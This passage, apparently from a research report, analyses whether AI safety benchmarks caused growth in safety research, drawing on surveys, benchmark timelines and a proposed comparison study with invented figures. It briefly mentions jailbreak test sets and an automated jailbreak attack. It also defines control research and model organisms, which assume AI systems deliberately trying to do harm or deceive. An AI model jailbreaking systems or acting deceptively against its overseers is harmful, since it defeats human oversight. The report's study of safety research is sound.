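In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics about benchmarks, but their aim was to learn why so few researchers in the field work with human participants. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so nearly everyone they reached was already in the field.

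Several interviewees described benchmarks as the easy option. One said a colleague running a large study of people wanted to return to benchmarks, where "you can spend a few months and get a good result". The same interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. In the survey, lack of time was the biggest obstacle to research with people, followed by lack of funding.

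Mainstream researchers have the same limits on time and money, so they could plausibly take up a safety benchmark because it requires little of either. But that would be an equally good reason to take up any other benchmark, and Bo and colleagues' participants had already decided to study safety and were choosing a method.

Some researchers had less choice of topic than others. One doctoral student, whose adviser wanted to improve benchmark scores, planned to fit in questions the student cared about while making the work "look like an AI research PhD". A paper from such a PhD could mislead readers about its author's motives, since the benchmark would be there to satisfy the adviser.

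Papers are an uncertain guide to motive because authors write them to persuade reviewers. Citing a 2022 study by Birhane and colleagues, Bo and colleagues say that machine learning favours technical and quantitative optimisation over effects on society. If so, researchers who care about those effects have a reason to play them down. Others may add a sentence about safety to please reviewers, even if they only want a better benchmark score.

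Benchmarks may let newcomers avoid the distinct culture of safety organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described close-knit networks that shared a jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation, and they saw a risk that members would come to think alike. Researchers don't need those connections to compete on a public leaderboard, as the Exness team's win in the Trojan Detection Challenge showed. However, the ethnography covers people inside the community, so it does not show how many outsiders the culture deterred or whether benchmarks brought them in.

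### Whether motive matters

Safety researchers disagree about whether motives matter. In an online discussion of university research, one participant argued that some work done for other reasons is more relevant to existential risk than work motivated by it, and that the community should judge research by its technical content. Another said that papers are often motivated by a mixture of an interesting machine learning problem, a student's interests and some thoughts about safety, which outsiders can't easily separate. A third spent about two hours reading academics' papers and websites, and found the work easy to summarise but the motives hard to identify.

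Some commenters raised the opposite worry in reply to *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a post by a doctoral student in Amsterdam who expected public interest in AI to bring many academics into the field. One commenter pointed out that students and their advisers need to publish in established venues, which usually want a demonstration that something works or a theory that explains a known phenomenon, so academic safety research would tend to concern near-term problems. Another feared that leading academics would be distracted by "shiny publishable projects" and be less dedicated to the core problems than a safety organisation would be, though academia might make up for this with more people and more rigour. A third expected most of the work to be easy to make progress on but less important, and some of it to speed up AI capabilities by accident, but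 thought that a tiny fraction, perhaps 0.05%, could be critical because academia is so large.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Technical content seems the right test of a finished paper, since a defence that stops attacks is just as useful if its inventor only wanted a publication. Motive matters more for what a researcher does next, especially when a score stops being a good measure of the problem. Someone who cares about the risk has a reason to notice this and build a better test, while someone who came for the score can keep raising it or move to another leaderboard. Research on one kind of novelty detection declined once scores neared their ceiling, as the critics would expect. But nobody seems to have compared the later work of the two groups, and researchers who care about the risk can also spend years on a bad measure.

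## Whether benchmarks caused the growth

No survey has asked researchers whether a benchmark made them change topic, so any claim about cause has to rest on comparisons. If benchmarks brought people in, research on problems with a good benchmark should have grown faster than research on similar problems without one, and growth should have sped up only after the benchmark came out. Existing data allow only rough versions of both comparisons.

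### Problems with and without a benchmark

Interpretability is the hardest case for advocates of benchmarks to explain. It overtook adversarial robustness in the conference tracker in 2023 without a dominant leaderboard, which shows that research on a problem can grow fast without a popular benchmark.

A score might still help a field grow, since interpretability might have grown even faster with a leaderboard, and adversarial robustness might have stayed small without its simple accuracy figure. The growth that took interpretability past robustness is also less impressive than it looks, because the tracker seems to leave most robustness papers out of its safety class. In CSET's citation clusters, robustness was still somewhat larger than interpretability in 2021.

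Advocates could point instead to two topics that have no standard benchmark and fewer than ten papers each in the tracker. One is control, which is research on ways to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. The other is model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it. But the low counts may have other explanations. Both became distinct topics only in about 2023, and much of the work appears outside the main conferences. The tracker also gives each paper a single subdomain, so it may count a paper that trains a deceptive model under scheming instead of model organisms.

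Other features of a problem could matter as much as a score. The judgments in this table are rough, and someone who knows the field well might change several of them.

| Problem | Widely used score | Established before 2020 | Cheap to study | Commercial demand | Safety papers at conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | No | Yes | Often | Some | Many |
| Adversarial robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Many |
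| Red-teaming of chatbots | Yes, since 2023 | No | Often | Strong | Many |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Several | No | Rarely | Some | Few |
| Agent foundations | No | Yes | Yes | Little | Few |
| Control | No | No | Rarely | Little until recently | Few |

Neither a topic's age nor its research costs explain the pattern. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, is older than the red-teaming of chatbots and needs little more than pen and paper, but it has about a tenth as many papers. Having a score doesn't explain the pattern either, because interpretability grew without one, while dangerous-capability evaluations are tests with scores and remain uncommon.

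Of the four explanations, commercial demand fits best, but six problems are too few to tell the explanations apart. A company that sells a chatbot has an obvious reason to care about jailbreaks, and until recently few companies had a reason to care about control. However, it is easy to find a commercial motive for a topic once you know it is popular. For interpretability, the best candidate for such a motive is probably the European privacy law, which Toner and Acharya mention only as a possibility.

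It is also getting harder to compare safety problems that have benchmarks with ones that don't. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, so probably few safety problems have none. If we instead compare problems with popular benchmarks to problems with obscure ones, we are partly comparing popular problems with unpopular ones, because a benchmark on a crowded topic has more potential users.

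### Which came first

The dates are more informative, at least for ruling things out.

| Test | Released | Research already under way | Other changes at about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection baseline | 2016 | A good deal, under older names | The paper also popularised a new way of framing the problem |
| RobustBench | 2020 | Rapid growth since about 2017 | None obvious |
| TruthfulQA | September 2021 | Work on factual accuracy and faithful summaries | ChatGPT, a little over a year later |
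| AdvBench | July 2023 | Users and researchers were already jailbreaking chatbots | A new automated attack, in the same paper |
| HarmBench and JailbreakBench | February and March 2024 | Many papers on jailbreaks | Chatbots in wide commercial use |

The out-of-distribution (OOD) detection baseline is the strongest case for the claim that benchmarks caused the growth. The baseline score was published before the growth, and the ODIN paper beat it within eight months. Even in this case, the problem's new name makes the growth look larger than it was.

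RobustBench offers the least support for the claim that benchmarks caused the growth, because rapid growth began before its release and doesn't seem to have sped up afterwards. TruthfulQA falls in between. The best evidence would be monthly counts of papers on false answers during the 14 months between its release and ChatGPT's, since ChatGPT could not have caused any rise then. Nobody appears to have published such counts.

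The jailbreak test sets are directly relevant to the steepest rise in the tracker's curve, between 2023 and 2024. Chatbot users were sharing jailbreaks within weeks of ChatGPT's release. AdvBench, which contains about 500 harmful requests and a similar number of harmful outputs, followed in July 2023. HarmBench and JailbreakBench were later designed to standardise the testing of attacks and defences.

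HarmBench and JailbreakBench came too late to have started the jump. The deadline for ICLR 2024 was in September 2023, and ICML's was in early February 2024, a few days before HarmBench came out. Only NeurIPS, with a deadline in May, left authors time to use either test set, and they would have had to work quickly. But the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, so the increase probably didn't happen only at NeurIPS. Both test sets may have contributed to growth in 2025 and 2026.

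AdvBench's timing fits better, since it came out about two months before ICLR's deadline. But it came with the striking discovery that a program could find strings of text that jailbreak several companies' chatbots. A researcher who wanted to improve on that attack needed a list of harmful requests, and could have written a passable one in a day or two. It seems more likely that the attack drew people in and that AdvBench saved them some work. The discovery of adversarial examples in 2013 probably played a similar role in image research.

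Researchers generally seem to build benchmarks for a risk after it has drawn attention. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (81%) test for risks that people already understood well, and only two look for entirely unforeseen ones. These figures roughly fit that pattern, but they are weak evidence for it because a risk can be well understood and still have few people working on it.

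### How far scientists will move

There is one good historical precedent for a benchmark bringing outsiders into a field, and money played a large part in it. Koch and Peterson describe how, in 1985, the DARPA programme manager Allen Sears proposed a speech recognition contest. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant, and every team had to share its methods. The first competition, in 1987, had two entries. A statistical system narrowly beat one based on hand-written rules, although linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering". Five more teams joined by invitation the next year, and the statistical system won easily.

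Koch and Peterson conclude that benchmarking let AI research "rapidly integrate talent", and the influx of statistical methods after 1987 supports this. But one researcher complained that the new evaluations were like being back in first grade. Researchers accepted them partly because other funding was scarce, so a safety benchmark that offers no grant is a much weaker incentive.

Benchmarks also compete with one another. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues examined which datasets researchers used in 26,691 papers on 133 machine learning tasks, such as recognising faces. They measured how concentrated this use was with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A coefficient of 0 means that papers use all of a task's datasets equally, and 1 means that they all use the same one. For example, if researchers used a task's five datasets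 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 times, the coefficient would be about 0.63 after the small-sample correction that Koch and colleagues applied.

The median task had a coefficient of 0.60 by 2020. Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by about 0.11 since 2015, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. Datasets from just 12 institutions accounted for more than half of the uses they traced. A new safety benchmark from a little-known university therefore starts at a disadvantage, and the success of a famous one may be partly due to its makers' reputation.

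Researchers also reuse datasets across tasks. In more than half of the computer vision communities, at least 71.9% of dataset use involved data created for a different task. The equivalent figure for language research was under 27.4%. This fits the early history of OOD detection, when researchers could test a detector on CIFAR-10 and other images they already had. It also suggests that familiar data can make a problem easy to start working on even if nobody builds a dataset for it. These findings don't show whether anyone changed topic, because the study tracked datasets, not people. The same researchers could work on one task for years while gradually settling on fewer datasets.

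Most evidence on what leads researchers to take up new topics comes from other sciences. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited grant applications on topics it had chosen. They mostly applied when the topic resembled their earlier work. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity affected whether researchers applied roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer mattered much less.

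Myers concluded that the costs of switching are large. The abstract of an earlier draft, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a funder would have to quadruple the money available, at an extra cost of $1 million a year, to get a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation. The draft called a change of that size qualitatively small.

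That price surely doesn't apply to machine learning. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, animals and staff, while a machine learning researcher can often download everything they need. A benchmark also makes switching easier, whereas a grant pays for it. But the effect of similarity probably still applies. If so, a benchmark will mainly attract people who were already working on something close to it, such as open-set recognition researchers who move to OOD detection, and these moves are the hardest to distinguish from relabelling.

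Researchers' work may also have less impact the further they move from their past focus. Hill and colleagues found this pattern and called it the pivot penalty. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praised the breadth of the data but raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also thought the study should have explored the benefits of pivoting more.

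A public score may reduce the penalty, because reviewers can see that a newcomer's method works without knowing who the newcomer is. The trading company that won a trojan detection track is one example, but nobody seems to have tested this systematically. A fair test would compare how newcomers' papers are received on problems that have a standard score and on problems that don't.

### Other causes of the growth

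The spread of chatbots is the strongest rival explanation. The deadline for ICLR 2023 passed two months before ChatGPT came out, and the deadline for ICML 2023 fell less than two months after. Everyone who submitted to a 2024 conference had at least ten months to react. This timing matches the tracker's curve, which rises modestly in 2023 and steeply in 2024. Chatbots can also explain why research grew at about the same time on problems with and without a leaderboard.

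Chatbots came too late to explain the early growth of research on adversarial robustness or OOD detection. After 2022, they may have made thousands of researchers curious about safety, but benchmarks may still have helped some of them turn that curiosity into papers. If so, some of those papers would not exist without the benchmarks.

New funding probably explains less. Even Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of only about 5% of the tracker's safety papers, and most of the growth came from outside the safety ecosystem. But if a professor moved into robustness with a grant from a national science agency or a company's research budget, the tracker would not count that money as safety funding. Such grants can also come with a benchmark, as the DARPA contests show.

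Conferences may have encouraged relabelling by adding safety to their lists of subject areas. The area an author chooses when submitting can affect who reviews the paper, so an author who chooses safety has a reason to mention it in the abstract, where the tracker's classifier will find it. An analyst could check this by looking for a jump in one conference's share of safety papers in the year it added the category, with no jump at the others. The three conferences have similar shares, with no obvious jump of this kind, although a small one would be easy to miss in yearly totals.

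AI-assisted writing should have raised output in every topic, which would leave safety's share of papers unchanged. But AI could also favour problems with benchmarks, because an agent can test many variations of a method by itself if a program can score each attempt. It would have more trouble with research that needs human judgment at every step. The same number of researchers could then write many more papers on a problem with a benchmark than on a topic like agent foundations. Anyone studying recruitment in recent years should therefore count people as well as papers.

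### A study that could separate the causes

Research on scientific prizes offers a model for a better study. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, identified 11,539 topics whose leading scientists had won prizes between 1970 and 2007. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had no prize but had grown at the same rate over the previous ten years on six measures, including papers, citations and newcomers. They then compared what happened afterwards.

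Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than the matched ones and attracting 37% more newcomers. Of the newcomers, 46.3% were at the start of their publishing careers, so they would not count as entrants in this report. Prizewinning topics also kept 55% more of their existing researchers. Funding did not explain the difference among topics with published NIH funding records.

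Jin and colleagues report a statistical association and do not claim that prizes caused the growth. Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, and matching on past growth doesn't remove that problem. The size of the difference is still a useful guide. If a benchmark increased a topic's growth about as much as a prize might, the effect would be valuable but would account for only a small part of a rise like the ninefold one in safety's share of conference papers since 2022.

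To adapt this method, an analyst would choose a problem that gained a benchmark (call it A) and a similar problem that did not (B). The two should have been growing at the same rate beforehand. The analyst would then look up the earlier publications of whoever led each paper and sort the papers into four groups:

- continuing authors, who had already published on the problem
- entrants from near-identical topics, such as open-set recognition in the case of OOD detection
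- entrants from distant topics, such as machine translation
- new students, who had not published before

Topics range from near-identical to distant. The analyst could use Myers's approach to measure how closely each entrant's earlier papers resemble the paper that introduced the benchmark, then read a sample to check that the measure makes sense.

If B shows what would have happened without the benchmark, the number of extra papers in A for each group is

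extra = *A*₂ − *A*₁ × (*B*₂ / *B*₁)

where 1 stands for the three years before the benchmark and 2 for the three years after. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Who led the paper | A before | A after | B before | B after | Extra papers in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing authors | 60 | 90 | 40 | 56 | 6 |
| Entrants from near-identical topics | 40 | 120 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Entrants from distant topics | 20 | 50 | 20 | 36 | 14 |
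| New students | 30 | 90 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 350 | 110 | 177 | 110 |

Papers by entrants from distant topics rose from 20 to 36 in B, or 1.8-fold. In A they rose from 20 to 50, which is 14 more than if A had grown at the same rate as B.

A had 200 more papers after the benchmark than before, but the comparison with B suggests that 90 of them would have appeared anyway. More than half of the other 110 come from people who were already working on nearly the same thing. From the same data, an advocate of benchmarks might count all 74 extra papers by entrants as recruitment, while a sceptic might count only the 14 by people from distant topics.

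Papers by students are also ambiguous evidence. A student whose adviser has studied the problem for ten years would probably have worked on it without a benchmark. If the adviser spent those years on machine translation, the paper is better evidence that the benchmark drew the student in, so the analyst should look up the adviser's history as well.

A single pair of problems would not be enough. If papers arrive more or less independently, the standard error on the 14 extra papers is about 15, so chance could easily produce them. With 20 similar pairs, the standard error on the average would fall to about 3, and an effect of 14 would be easy to distinguish from chance. There may not be 20 safety benchmarks that are popular enough and have a suitable comparison, in which case the analyst would have to include benchmarks from the rest of machine learning.

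Good comparisons are hard to find for safety problems. Distributional shift and side effects are two of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, and only distributional shift soon had a test that anyone with an image classifier could run. But work on side effects mostly uses reinforcement learning, which has its own researchers and trends. Many safety topics are also too new to be matched over ten years.

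Even a well-matched comparison could overstate the benchmark's effect if the benchmark drew researchers away from B. Suppose that five of the papers by entrants from distant topics would have been about B without the benchmark. B would then have had 41 such papers, and so, by the same reasoning, would A. Together they would have had 82 instead of the actual 86, so the benchmark would have added four papers to safety research as a whole, not the 14 in the original calculation. Toner and Acharya's suggestion that adversarial examples crowded out related problems indicates that this error could occur in practice.

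The study would also miss company researchers who changed topics but never published, and it would not measure whether the extra papers made any system safer. Its most serious weakness would be that people choose which problems to build benchmarks for. If they tend to pick problems that are about to become popular for other reasons, A will outgrow B even if the benchmark has no effect.

A funder could get around that with a lottery. It could collect proposals for benchmarks on 40 neglected problems, fund a random 20, and count the entrants to each of the 40 problems five years later. This would be slow and fairly expensive, and it might still miss the effect if, as Hendrycks and Woodside expected, only a few benchmarks ever become popular. If each benchmark has a one in 20 chance of becoming popular, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 funded ones will.
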